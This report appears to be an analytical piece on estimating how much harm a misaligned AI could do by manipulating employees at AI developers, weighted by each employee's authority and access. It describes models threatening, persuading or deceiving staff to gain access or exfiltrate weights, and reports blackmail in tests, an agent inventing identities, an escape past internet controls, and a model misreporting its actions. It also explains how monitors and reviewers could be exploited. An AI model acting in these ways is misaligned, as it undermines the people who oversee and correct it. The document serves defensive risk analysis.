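# Weighting AI manipulation risk by the authority and access of the targeted employee

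## What is being estimated, and why counting successes is not enough

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them in-house. An engineer asks the model to debug a script, or a researcher asks it what an experiment showed, and then makes a decision based partly on the answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this stage internal deployment. It falls between research and public release, when employees use models "for practical work". AI manipulation risk inside a developer is the risk that the model uses this position to harm the company by steering its staff's decisions. The harm depends on whom the model sways, what that person can approve or access, and who checks the result, so counting how often a model manipulates a test subject measures only part of the risk.

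The concern is with misaligned systems, which pursue a goal contrary to that of their developers or users. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a goal can survive training because nothing in the training environments selects against it or because the model learns to hide it. Whatever the goal is, the system would have reason to escape the restrictions on it, for instance by copying its own weights (its learned parameters) to a server outside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a rogue model could undermine safety research or tamper with the training of its successors, for example by poisoning data or evaluations that it helps to produce. To do any of this, the model will often need an employee to grant the access, run the command or accept the result.

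A manipulation attack is an attempt by a misaligned AI system to steer an employee's decision towards an outcome that serves the system and harms the employee or the company. A staff decision that comes out wrong for this reason is a compromised decision. Dassanayake and colleagues divide the attacks into three types:

- Incentivisation changes what the employee stands to gain or lose. The system may offer a reward, or it may threaten, perhaps with compromising information that it has pieced together from conversations and public sources.
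- Persuasion changes what the employee believes or values through argument. The reasons may look sound, or they may play on emotional, social or cognitive biases.
- Deception plants a false belief, either through a false claim or through the omission of contrary evidence.

Real attacks would probably mix these. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model earns credit with a safety team through useful contributions. It then presents its requests for wider access as a way to speed up safety work and gathers advocates among the researchers. Finally, it persuades them to let it work on its own weights for an evaluation, possibly without sending any single message that looks like an attack.

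The paper addresses whether models would attempt manipulation by citing Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. There was much less evidence on whether models would succeed inside a company. According to the paper, as of July 2025 nobody had tested whether a frontier model could pursue a misaligned goal through manipulation in a realistic environment.

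### Safety cases and two yardsticks

Dassanayake and colleagues want developers to address this risk in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. It sets out the conditions under which the argument holds (its scope), what "safe enough" means (its objectives), and the arguments and evidence that the system meets those objectives. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. Critics object that an adequate one is so hard to write and review that the exercise can produce false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The practice is young in frontier AI. Feakins,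 Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate nascent. In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), but by November it listed them among its new processes.

The manipulation paper contains two numbers that a developer could write into such a case. One supports an "inability argument", the claim that the model could not manipulate staff successfully even if it tried. In the proposed tests, a participant who resembles "a typical company employee" works on an ordinary task with help from an AI assistant. The assistant also has a hidden side task that requires the participant to take one particular action, such as handing over a password or running a command that needs privileges the assistant lacks. Testers count how often participants take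 that action. The inability claim holds if the success rate is below 0.1% on each task at 99% confidence, which takes many trials to establish.

The other number limits an outcome. It caps the probability that the model exfiltrates its own weights at one in a million (10^-6) per year. Both figures are illustrations, not standards the authors recommend. The paper's control arguments come closer to an outcome because they compare a risk threshold with a red team's measured chance of causing unacceptable harm through stand-in employees while the safeguards are running. Trustworthiness arguments hold that the model would not try to cause such harm, and the authors think nobody can currently supply good enough evidence of this for highly capable models.

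### What lies between the two numbers

The success rate is the share of test attempts that succeed, while the exfiltration limit is the probability per year of one particular loss. Because the units differ, it is not meaningful that the limit is a thousand times smaller. To estimate the yearly probability of that loss from the success rate, a developer needs to know how many attempts occur each year, which employees they reach, and what happens after an employee gives in.

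Suppose a model misleads two people at the same company. An analyst accepts a flattering reading of a benchmark result and puts it in a draft that three colleagues will rewrite. An infrastructure engineer accepts an equally false explanation of why a job needs to read the model's weights, and grants the permission. Counting successes would treat these two cases as equal. But only the engineer's decision gave access to something the model could not already reach, and the harm from that decision depends on whether anyone reviews it before it takes effect. A second engineer who has to approve the permission could still stop it, but if it takes effect at once, the next chance to stop it may be an audit weeks later, after the weights have been taken.

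Setting a separate threshold for each task does not solve this problem. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing actions that range from giving up a password to making a key company decision, and their example threshold is 0.1% for all of them. A password for a scratch server would count as much as one for the weight store. They do recognise that employees differ in what they can access. They propose testing whether a model knows which administrative privileges staff have, and building simulated temptations around a fake employee with such privileges, but their example thresholds do not reflect these differences.

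A uniform bar requires no judgement about consequences, and differences between employees would hardly matter if the success rate were low enough for all of them. How low it must be depends on the number of attempts. The paper stresses that an internally deployed system meets people across many roles and can keep trying without fatigue, so even a small rate may leave some successes every year, and it then matters a great deal which employees are manipulated. It also expects inability arguments to fail as models improve.

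A count of successes leaves out how much authority the target had and how close the attempt came to succeeding. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, so the attempt would add nothing to a count of successes. But the maintainer had the power to accept code into software that the public uses, and AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

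The incident is weak evidence about risk inside a developer. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse, some of the task prompts contained errors, and agents took out-of-scope actions in only 10 of 122 runs. The agent was pursuing the task AISI had set, and AISI cannot yet tell how far it believed the people were real. The incident does establish that a current model, without any instruction to deceive, will sometimes target the person who can grant approval.

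### The unwitting insider

The engineer who granted the permission did nothing disloyal, and was what nuclear security calls an unwitting insider. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 International Atomic Energy Agency guide for operators of nuclear facilities, defines an unwitting insider as a person with authorised access and no intent or motivation to do harm, whom an adversary exploits without that person's awareness. Its example is an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. The guide distinguishes unwitting insiders from insider adversaries, who act with awareness, intent and motivation.

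Much personnel vetting is designed to find insider adversaries. The trustworthiness assessments in the IAEA guide check for motives such as debts, adherence to an ideology of concern, a desire for revenge, addiction, and severe dissatisfaction with work or private life. An unwitting insider has no such motive. A conscientious engineer with clean finances passes the assessment and every renewal, but can still approve a harmful change because a trusted tool gave a false reason for it.

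Vetting still has some value against manipulation attacks. An employee who takes a bribe or yields to blackmail knows that something is wrong, and heavy debts or a damaging secret may show up in a background check. Vetting doesn't cover deception and persuasion, where the employee acts in good faith, so a company has to rely on measures that work whatever the person intends. The IAEA guide includes several, such as awareness training and limits on any one person's access (the systems, data and places the person can actually reach) and authority (what the person may approve, order or stop). Insider-threat practitioners also use access and authority, together with knowledge, to describe what an insider could do.

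Official US definitions of insider risk include unintentional harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, under which an insider may use authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. The paper proposes treating the AI model as the insider, with the model holding the access. In a manipulation attack, however, the employee is the insider and the model is the adversary, so the employee's access and authority add to what the model can reach by itself.

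Safety cases that assume misalignment can still omit the AI's influence over employees. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a worked example, the RobotCorp case, with insider-risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The RobotCorp case is an argument that monitoring, controls or resilience will deal with the actions of an AI assumed to be misaligned. It does not cover the AI's malign influence over human employees.

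### A formula for the yearly risk

In safety engineering, ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) presents this alongside Kaplan and Garrick's older definition, which consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate AI risk by multiplying the frequency of the events that start a harmful sequence, the probability that the whole sequence occurs, and the size of the resulting harm. They argue that the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks measure only the source of a risk, and that capability-based analyses often miss "target specificity", a problem similar to that of counting successes. *Open Problems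 in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise calls for explicit models of the steps between what a system can do and the damage that follows.

For staff decisions, the same decomposition gives:

yearly risk = sum over decision types of n × a × s × f × C

This is a standard risk decomposition applied to a new case. Dassanayake and colleagues do not propose it, and no published method appears to weight manipulation risk in this way. The symbols mean the following, each for one type of decision:

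- n, the exposure, is the number of decisions of that type each year in which the AI supplies input.
- a, the attempt rate, is the share of those decisions in which the AI tries to manipulate the person deciding.
- s, the success rate, is the chance that one attempt compromises the decision.
- f, the check failure probability, is the chance that every later check fails, given a compromised decision. A check is any step after the decision that could catch or undo it, such as a second reviewer, a test or an audit.
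- C, the consequence weight, is the harm of a compromised decision that nobody catches, on one numerical scale for all decision types.

In Murray and colleagues' terms, n × a is the frequency, s × f is the probability of the sequence, and C is the harm. An inability argument applies only to s, and a trustworthiness argument applies to a.

The factors can be multiplied without assuming they are independent, as long as each one is conditional on those before it. For example, f is how often reviewers miss a decision that a capable model has worked to make look right, which may be much higher than how often they miss honest mistakes. Averaging is a more serious problem. If one decision type includes both harmless and dangerous approvals, and the model concentrates its attempts on the dangerous ones, the product of the averages will be too low.

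The formula also lets us compare manipulation risk with the one-in-a-million limit. If C is the chance that an uncaught decision of a given type ends with the model's weights outside the company, the sum is the expected number of such losses a year through manipulation. When that number is very small, it is nearly equal to the probability of a loss. It would have to be well below the limit, because in the paper's example the same limit also covers exfiltration by cyberattack.

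To cover a wider range of harms, C needs a common numerical scale, which many risk assessments lack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that standards accept qualitative and semi-quantitative measures as well as numbers. But because the formula multiplies C by other terms, ranking the harms is not enough, and a weight twice as large has to represent twice the harm. A single total also hides the difference between many small losses and one rare disaster, which is a reason to show the separate terms alongside the sum.

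Splitting the estimate into five factors is also a choice. Murray and colleagues found that smaller parts are easier to estimate and show where mitigation would help, but each extra split commits the modeller to particular pathways and so leaves out others. They intend their method to cover harmful manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it extensively only in cyber offence. They acknowledge that there is little data on realised AI harm to check any such model against, and there is even less on manipulation of a developer's own staff. A company can take n from its logs, at least roughly, but the other four factors need experiments, evidence from neighbouring fields or expert judgement.

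## Listing the staff decisions that matter

The formula adds up risk over types of decision, so a developer first has to choose which types to include. Employees make too many decisions to list them all, and working through job titles would fill the list with routine ones. It is more efficient for the developer to start with an outcome it could not accept, work out what state its systems would have to be in for that outcome to occur, and then look for every decision that could put them in that state or leave them there.

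Safety engineers have a structured version of this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst models an organisation as a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people or machines. Each controller gives instructions to the level below and gets feedback from it. The analyst lists the losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then asks how each instruction could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the standard questions, which are whether harm could follow if the controller never gives the instruction, gives a wrong one, or gives it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration.

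*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent in-house. All three methods come from a tradition used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The losses considered include the theft of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. One of the paper's eight hazards is a mismatch between the safeguards and what the deployed model can do. Several kinds of staff decision could create that hazard. Someone may conclude that a model is less capable than it is, or approve its deployment with safeguards tuned to its predecessor. An engineer may merge a change that weakens the monitoring, or grant the model a permission that the safeguards were not built for. These decisions fall into four families: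 safety evaluation sign-offs, deployment approvals, code review and security permissions.

STPA does not specifically address manipulation, so the inventory needs one more test. A decision belongs on the list if a wrong result could lead to one of the losses and an AI supplied some of what the person relied on. Each entry should also be narrow. An entry such as "approves code changes" would group a typo fix with a change to the weight store's access rules, which would bring back the averaging problem.

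Even a careful list will have gaps. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, know of no hazard-analysis technique that guarantees finding every pathway. Carlucci and colleagues had one language model generate candidate loss scenarios and a separate instance group them into types, and they caution that using models this way can skew which scenarios get considered. If a developer used a misaligned model to help list staff decisions, the model could deliberately leave one out.

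### Responsibilities with no named owner

An inventory entry needs a name or a role against it, and public documents often do not supply one. Carlucci and colleagues used a method called STECA to read safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation as if they were the design of a control system, recording whatever the design left unspecified. They found about 50 points to resolve. Four responsibilities had no named owner at all:

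- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing the quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

They found a similar gap one level up. The documents describe the mechanisms that enforce access rules, command restrictions and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach), but not who writes the policies behind them. They also name an officer who can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it.

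These findings are based on public documents, and the companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally. Other analysts might also have drawn the control structure differently. But a developer can easily check its own records for gaps, and a real gap would make manipulation easier. If nobody clearly has the job of pausing a model, the model only has to convince each worried employee that the decision is someone else's.

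Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings. They argue that quantitative modelling does not work for loss of control because there is no established way to split the pathways into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and there is no mature test of what models are inclined to do. This is a serious objection to putting numbers into the formula, but a weaker objection to making the list. They describe their results as a set of candidates that someone with operational data inside a developer should prioritise.

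### Safety evaluation sign-offs

An employee who signs off a safety evaluation accepts a conclusion about a model, for example that its capabilities fall below a threshold or that its remaining risk is acceptable. The sign-off doesn't directly release the model, but it determines which safeguards the model needs, and later approvals rely on it.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. After colleagues comment on the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those two bodies must approve the decision only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal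 risk, the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger that other developers already create.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders assesses safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The advisory group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. These roles may change because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

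Google DeepMind is less specific. In a February post about its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) assigned the review of safety cases to "the appropriate corporate governance body". The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (April 2026), added a governance section, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin.

Some documents place responsibility with a company instead of a person. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes one legal entity responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and another for complying with the EU's code of practice. That may settle who is liable, but the inventory still has to list the people who sign, because they are the ones a model could manipulate.

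Those people mostly read reports, and the underlying evidence may already have passed through several AI systems. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI agents now generate data and environments for testing models, and summarise, filter and analyse the results. One developer has acknowledged that its teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". So the AI's share is better measured by how many of the main findings a person has traced back to raw outputs than by who wrote the final text.

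A company can withdraw a sign-off in a day, but it cannot undo what a wrongly cleared model has done in the meantime. The error might be found at the next assessment, or later if the next team reuses the same flawed test.

### Code review

Code review involves many more people. An approved change enters a shared codebase and may then reach a training pipeline, a monitor or a sandbox. The approver is often an ordinary engineer who reviews several such requests a day.

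Nearly everything the engineer reads may come from an AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic. The agent that writes a change usually explains it too, and a second model may comment on it before the engineer does. Carlucci and colleagues expect the explanation to anchor the review. An engineer who has just read what the code is meant to do will tend to confirm that account instead of working out what the code does, and care or extra time does not remove the effect. They inferred this from the structure of the review process and did not measure it in real reviewers. They also assumed that the agent was not trying to evade the controls. If it were, it could write its explanation to exploit the anchoring.

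The engineer may not have the monitor's assessment either. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agent sessions after they finish, so a warning can arrive when the code is already in use.

Reverting a change is usually quick, but reverting a data filter does not fix a model already trained on the data it let through. Some types of error also take longer to notice than others. A broken build is obvious within minutes, while a hidden backdoor may never fail a test. Carlucci and colleagues describe how detection could get harder over time as agents write more of the tests and documentation, because the agents' judgements become part of the baseline that reviewers use to recognise something abnormal.

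It makes sense to split code review by what the code controls, with separate entries for changes to monitoring, access rules, training data and research code, which can include the scripts that run evaluations. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that AI-assisted review is mainly relevant to infrastructure code, because research code enters the main codebase less consistently.

### Deployment approvals

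A deployment approval gives a model more users, more access or both. Approval for internal deployment is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November 2026 safety post.

Some of the signatories also sign off on evaluations. At Anthropic, the RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was extending its safety case reviews from external launches to large internal deployments of models that reach its critical capability levels for machine-learning research.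 Pistillo and colleagues conclude that humans, usually senior staff, still make consequential go/no-go decisions. They want developers to publish a list of the decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as those on large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. That list would be a good first draft of this part of the inventory.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Some of the evidence behind this release decision is public. The company said the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes three problems found in tests: the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission,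 used external tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report did not identify these evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The evidence was mixed. The model was less prone to give up on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within authorised limits. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting to users. The shortfall was small by that account, so a modest change in how someone presented the results might have reversed the judgement. There is no public sign that anyone tried this. But a model that misreports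 its own actions is a poor source for the people deciding whether to release it, so the inventory entry for this decision should record which findings came from logs and which came from the model's own account.

Outside test results for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, were available at about the same time. AISI had tested that model in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one made through software that others depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Press accounts do not show whether OpenAI's leadership weighed these results when it shelved GPT-6.1, or who made the final decision.

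OpenAI can reverse its decision to hold the model back at any time, though it loses time and revenue by waiting. A release is harder to reverse. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall published weights or undo what users and agents have already done with the model. An incident might reveal within hours that a release was unsafe, or the problem might go unnoticed for months.

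Restarting paused work requires a similar approval. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 many of OpenAI's research workloads were on hold until they met a tougher security standard. Someone has to decide whether each workload meets it, probably while colleagues wait to resume.

### Security permissions

Granting a permission can give a model, or a person acting on its advice, access to a credential, a network route or the model weights. Depending on the resource, the approver may be the system's owner, a security engineer or any employee supervising an agent when it asks to run a command. Carlucci and colleagues assume that access to the most sensitive assets needs more than one party. OpenAI gives only authorised staff interface access to model parameters, and uses rate limits, monitoring and regular reviews of the access controls.

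The approver typically sees a request and a reason, and an agent may have written both. Approvers are also under pressure to agree quickly. Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which Pistillo and colleagues cite to explain why human approval becomes a bottleneck. An employee who keeps holding up an agent has a reason to give it broader permissions so that it stops asking.

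This family should include permission to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* disclosed that the models in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, were running with reduced refusals of cyber requests. Lowering refusals is a normal way to measure what a model can do, and nothing suggests that a model talked anyone into it. But the decision has large consequences, and an inventory limited to passwords and file access would omit it. OpenAI later tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

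Revoking a permission takes moments but does not recover weights that have already left. Monitoring may quickly reveal a dramatic misuse, but a slow accumulation of exceptions is harder to notice. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions that each seemed reasonable could pile up while other controls loosened under the same pressure for speed. The list therefore needs to include renewing an exception or letting it continue, as well as granting it.

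### Decisions not to act

Some decisions, such as letting an exception run on, are easy to miss because they leave little trace. An approval usually creates a record, but an employee's decision not to mention something odd does not. STPA's question about instructions that a controller never gives prompts the analyst to list such decisions, including closing an alert, declining to escalate and leaving a run going.

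Much can depend on how staff decide to respond to an alert. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past the controls that kept it off the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours after that, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. OpenAI now has a control that halts a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家. With a control that fast, most of any future delay would come from people deciding whether to use it, so a model that could make them hesitate would gain time.

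OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. If a responder had wrongly closed that alert, the company could have lost all of that warning time. The responder would also have relied partly on AI to understand the alert, because in the new system reviewer models and investigative agents examine the activity before deciding whether it needs human review.

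Many alerts never reach a person. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised them, according to company reports cited by Pistillo and colleagues. Staff decide how the filter works and how much human review to pay for, but nobody on the staff decides to ignore the unread transcripts. The inventory therefore includes those two choices, along with the closing of each alert that reaches a person.

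Reopening an alert is easy in principle, but someone needs a reason to do it, and often the reason will be that the harm has already happened. Decisions to close an alert or not to raise a concern are also harder to count than approvals. A developer can find closed alerts in its logs, but it would have to rely on interviews or samples of past sessions to find concerns that staff never raised.

### A completed entry

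The entry below is for a hypothetical developer that follows Anthropic's published procedure for Risk Reports. The rows on signatories, timing, documents and later checks come from Anthropic's policy. The other rows are illustrative, and the numbers in the row on AI's share are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept the Risk Report as an adequate assessment |
| Harm it could permit | A misaligned model stays in use behind safeguards too weak for it |
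| What it releases | The development and deployment plans that depend on the report |
| Who takes it | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Exposure (n) | 2 to 4 a year, given a report every three to six months and some AI input to each |
| Evidence they read | The report, comments from colleagues, and any outside feedback |
| AI's share of the evidence | AI wrote or summarised the support for 14 of 20 main findings; staff checked raw outputs for 5 of those 14 (invented) |
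| Failure to act | Not asking for a further evaluation when the results are doubtful |
| Can the company reverse it? | It can withdraw the approval within a day, but cannot undo what the model has done or helped to train |
| When an error would show | Probably at the next report, three to six months later, unless an incident or a staff warning comes first |
| Later checks, for separate assessment | Notice to the board and the Trust; an unredacted copy for at least 200 employees |

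## Grading roles by access, authority and knowledge

The inventory lists decisions, but the formula also needs a weight for the harm each decision could do. Governments and nuclear operators already grade jobs by the damage their holders could cause, and a developer can adapt three of their methods. Nobody designed these methods to address manipulation by an AI system, so the adaptations below are new.

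### What an insider can use

The IAEA lists access, authority and knowledge as attributes of insiders. Knowledge ranges from limited familiarity with a facility to enough expertise to get around its protection systems.

The guide treats the three attributes separately because a person can do serious harm without having all of them. Its example is a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a facility but could issue a counterfeit delivery order to an outside location. A company that graded staff by physical access alone would rank this manager near the bottom. Similarly, a research director at an AI developer may have no permissions on the weight store but have the authority to tell an engineer to copy a model.

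The IAEA advises operators to build scenarios by pairing each target with a defined insider, then working out which actions the insider would have to take, where, and which protective measures they would encounter. Targets can include both the material and the equipment that protects it. In one of the guide's examples, an insider alters the detection level of a radiation monitor. The direct consequences might be acceptable, but the act is so easy that the operator may still need to prevent it. At an AI developer, the equivalent pairing would be a monitoring system and an engineer who can change its alert threshold.

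The IAEA also recommends a graded approach, in which protection increases with the threat, the attractiveness of the material and the potential consequences. The same principle applies to staff, so network administrators and people who handle nuclear material should face more frequent and thorough trustworthiness checks than human resources staff. But the guide has no numerical scale for staff, so it can't be used to determine how much more a network administrator's decisions should count.

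### Scores for likelihood and impact

The *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), sets out a numerical method for assessing the whole workforce by what each role can access. An organisation first identifies its assets and the threats to them. Staff who know the critical assets then work through possible insider acts under five headings: unauthorised disclosure, corruption of a process, giving third parties access, physical sabotage and electronic sabotage.

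Assessors score each insider act from 1 to 5, separately for likelihood and impact, and record the assumptions behind each score and the roles that would make the act possible. They then plot the acts on a five-by-five grid, look for anomalies and divide the grid into priorities. The organisation records the results in a register and reviews it at least once a year. NPSA has found that many strategic risk registers have only one entry for insider risk, without the detail needed to manage it.

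NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* applies the method to a fictional manufacturer with about 500 people. The security manager's asset register marks the production line as critical because the company has no fallback for it. A new AI-driven robotic arm is not critical, since production could continue more slowly without it. The register also marks engineering as critical, because only one engineer has the specialist knowledge to maintain the old line. The main threats are espionage, criminal damage, accidents, and resentment after a round of redundancies. Five of the resulting entries show how the scoring works:

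| Possible act | Likelihood | Impact | Roles identified | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the production line | 4 | 4 | Potentially all staff, plus visitors, contractors and suppliers | 1 |
| Give a competitor a computer password | 3 | 4 | All staff | 1 |
| Damage the robotic arm | 4 | 1 | As for the production line, plus the AI technician | 2 |
| Sell staff details from the HR database | 2 | 4 | HR, finance, the corporate director, IT support | 3 |
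| Create a false employee to collect wages | 1 | 2 | HR staff | 4 |

The false employee scores low on likelihood because a senior colleague has to authorise each new record, so the fraud would need two people. The entry on passwords comes closest to a manipulation attack. One of its assumptions is that an outsider could get a password from any member of staff through social engineering (tricking people into breaking security).

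NPSA leaves the final ranking to the company's judgement. The company seems to have given likelihood more weight than impact here, since it ranks damage to the robotic arm above the sale of staff details.

### Grading posts by potential damage

The US federal government grades a post by what its holder could do, whoever that turns out to be. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), which was still in force in August 2026, requires agencies to place each national security post at one of three levels:

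- Noncritical-sensitive posts could cause significant or serious damage to national security.
- Critical-sensitive posts could cause exceptionally grave damage.
- Special-sensitive posts could cause inestimable damage.

The critical-sensitive level covers posts with access to classified information, but also people who approve war plans, grant security clearances or audit other critical functions. For several types of post, the rules refer to harm through "neglect, action, or inaction", which suits an inventory that includes decisions not to act.

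A second scale covers risks to the government's own work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of public trust positions and investigative requirements*, last amended in June 2026, agencies grade posts as high, moderate or low risk according to their potential to harm "the efficiency or integrity of the service". A post graded critical-sensitive or special-sensitive on the first scale is automatically high risk, and a noncritical-sensitive post is at least moderate risk.

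Agencies must use a common procedure to assign these grades. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Position Designation Tool* guides officials through its four steps. Officials examine the position description, consulting managers and security staff where necessary, and judge how much damage each duty could allow. The final grade determines how thorough a background investigation the holder needs.

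The superseded 2010 edition of *Position Designation of National Security and Public Trust Positions* scored posts by their duties. A post received 50 points for each category of duty with a potentially severe impact on public trust, 15 for a moderate impact and 1 for a limited impact. A total of 50 or more made the post high risk, and 16 to 49 made it moderate risk. A post with limited-impact duties in all 13 categories would have had only 13 points before adjustments, too few for a moderate rating.

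Officials then adjusted the total for the scope of the programme and for supervision. Close technical supervision took 15 points off a post with 50, enough to move it from high to moderate risk. Managers had to receive at least the same level as their employees because they were responsible for the outcome of the work. OPM's *Position Designation System with Glossary 2017* (2017), a later edition, also bases sensitivity levels on the degree of potential damage.

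### Adapting the grades to manipulation

All three methods were designed largely to address disloyal employees, so motive affects how organisations use them. In NPSA's fictional company, resentment among production staff is one reason sabotage of the line scores 4 for likelihood. Under NPSA's ten-step outline of insider risk assessment, assessors consider whether loyalty to family or country could motivate or coerce someone. The US grades exist mainly to set the depth of vetting. But an unwitting insider may be contented and loyal, so the likelihood estimate should exclude motive and vetting results, except for attacks that use bribery or blackmail.

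Past insider cases are also a poor guide to how often manipulation will happen. The same NPSA outline cites a 2013 study in which 76% of cases were self-initiated, meaning that employees saw an opportunity to exploit their access after joining. An AI that looks for useful employees would produce a different pattern.

A single likelihood score also combines factors that the risk formula keeps separate. NPSA lists six factors to consider when scoring likelihood. The second column below is a proposal for where each belongs when the threat is manipulation.

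| NPSA's likelihood factor | Place in the formula |
|---|---|
| Whether the organisation is a realistic target | Attempt rate (a) |
| Attacks on similar organisations | Evidence for a and for the success rate (s), though little exists |
| Security culture | s, and check failure probability (f) where it affects reviewers |
| Countermeasures | s if they work before the decision, f if they work after it |
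| The workforce's ability to carry out the act | Mostly drops out |
| The workforce's access | Consequence weight (C) |

Exposure to the AI (n) is not on NPSA's list, so it has to be added. An on-call engineer may accept dozens of AI suggestions in a shift, while a finance director with much wider authority may take only a few decisions a month with any AI input. A director who never opens a chat window is still exposed each time they rely on an AI-written summary. Since n already counts decisions made with AI input, a developer should not also raise C for people who use AI heavily.

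An employee's ability has little effect on the grade because the model can supply it. A disloyal employee needs to know how to get around a control, but a manipulated one can paste in a command that the model wrote. A junior engineer's lack of expertise is therefore no reason for a lower grade. Knowledge still matters if the employee has information that would be useful to the model, such as what the monitors detect, and the inventory should list disclosure of that information as a separate entry. Expertise may also help someone recognise a false explanation, but that would affect s rather than the grade.

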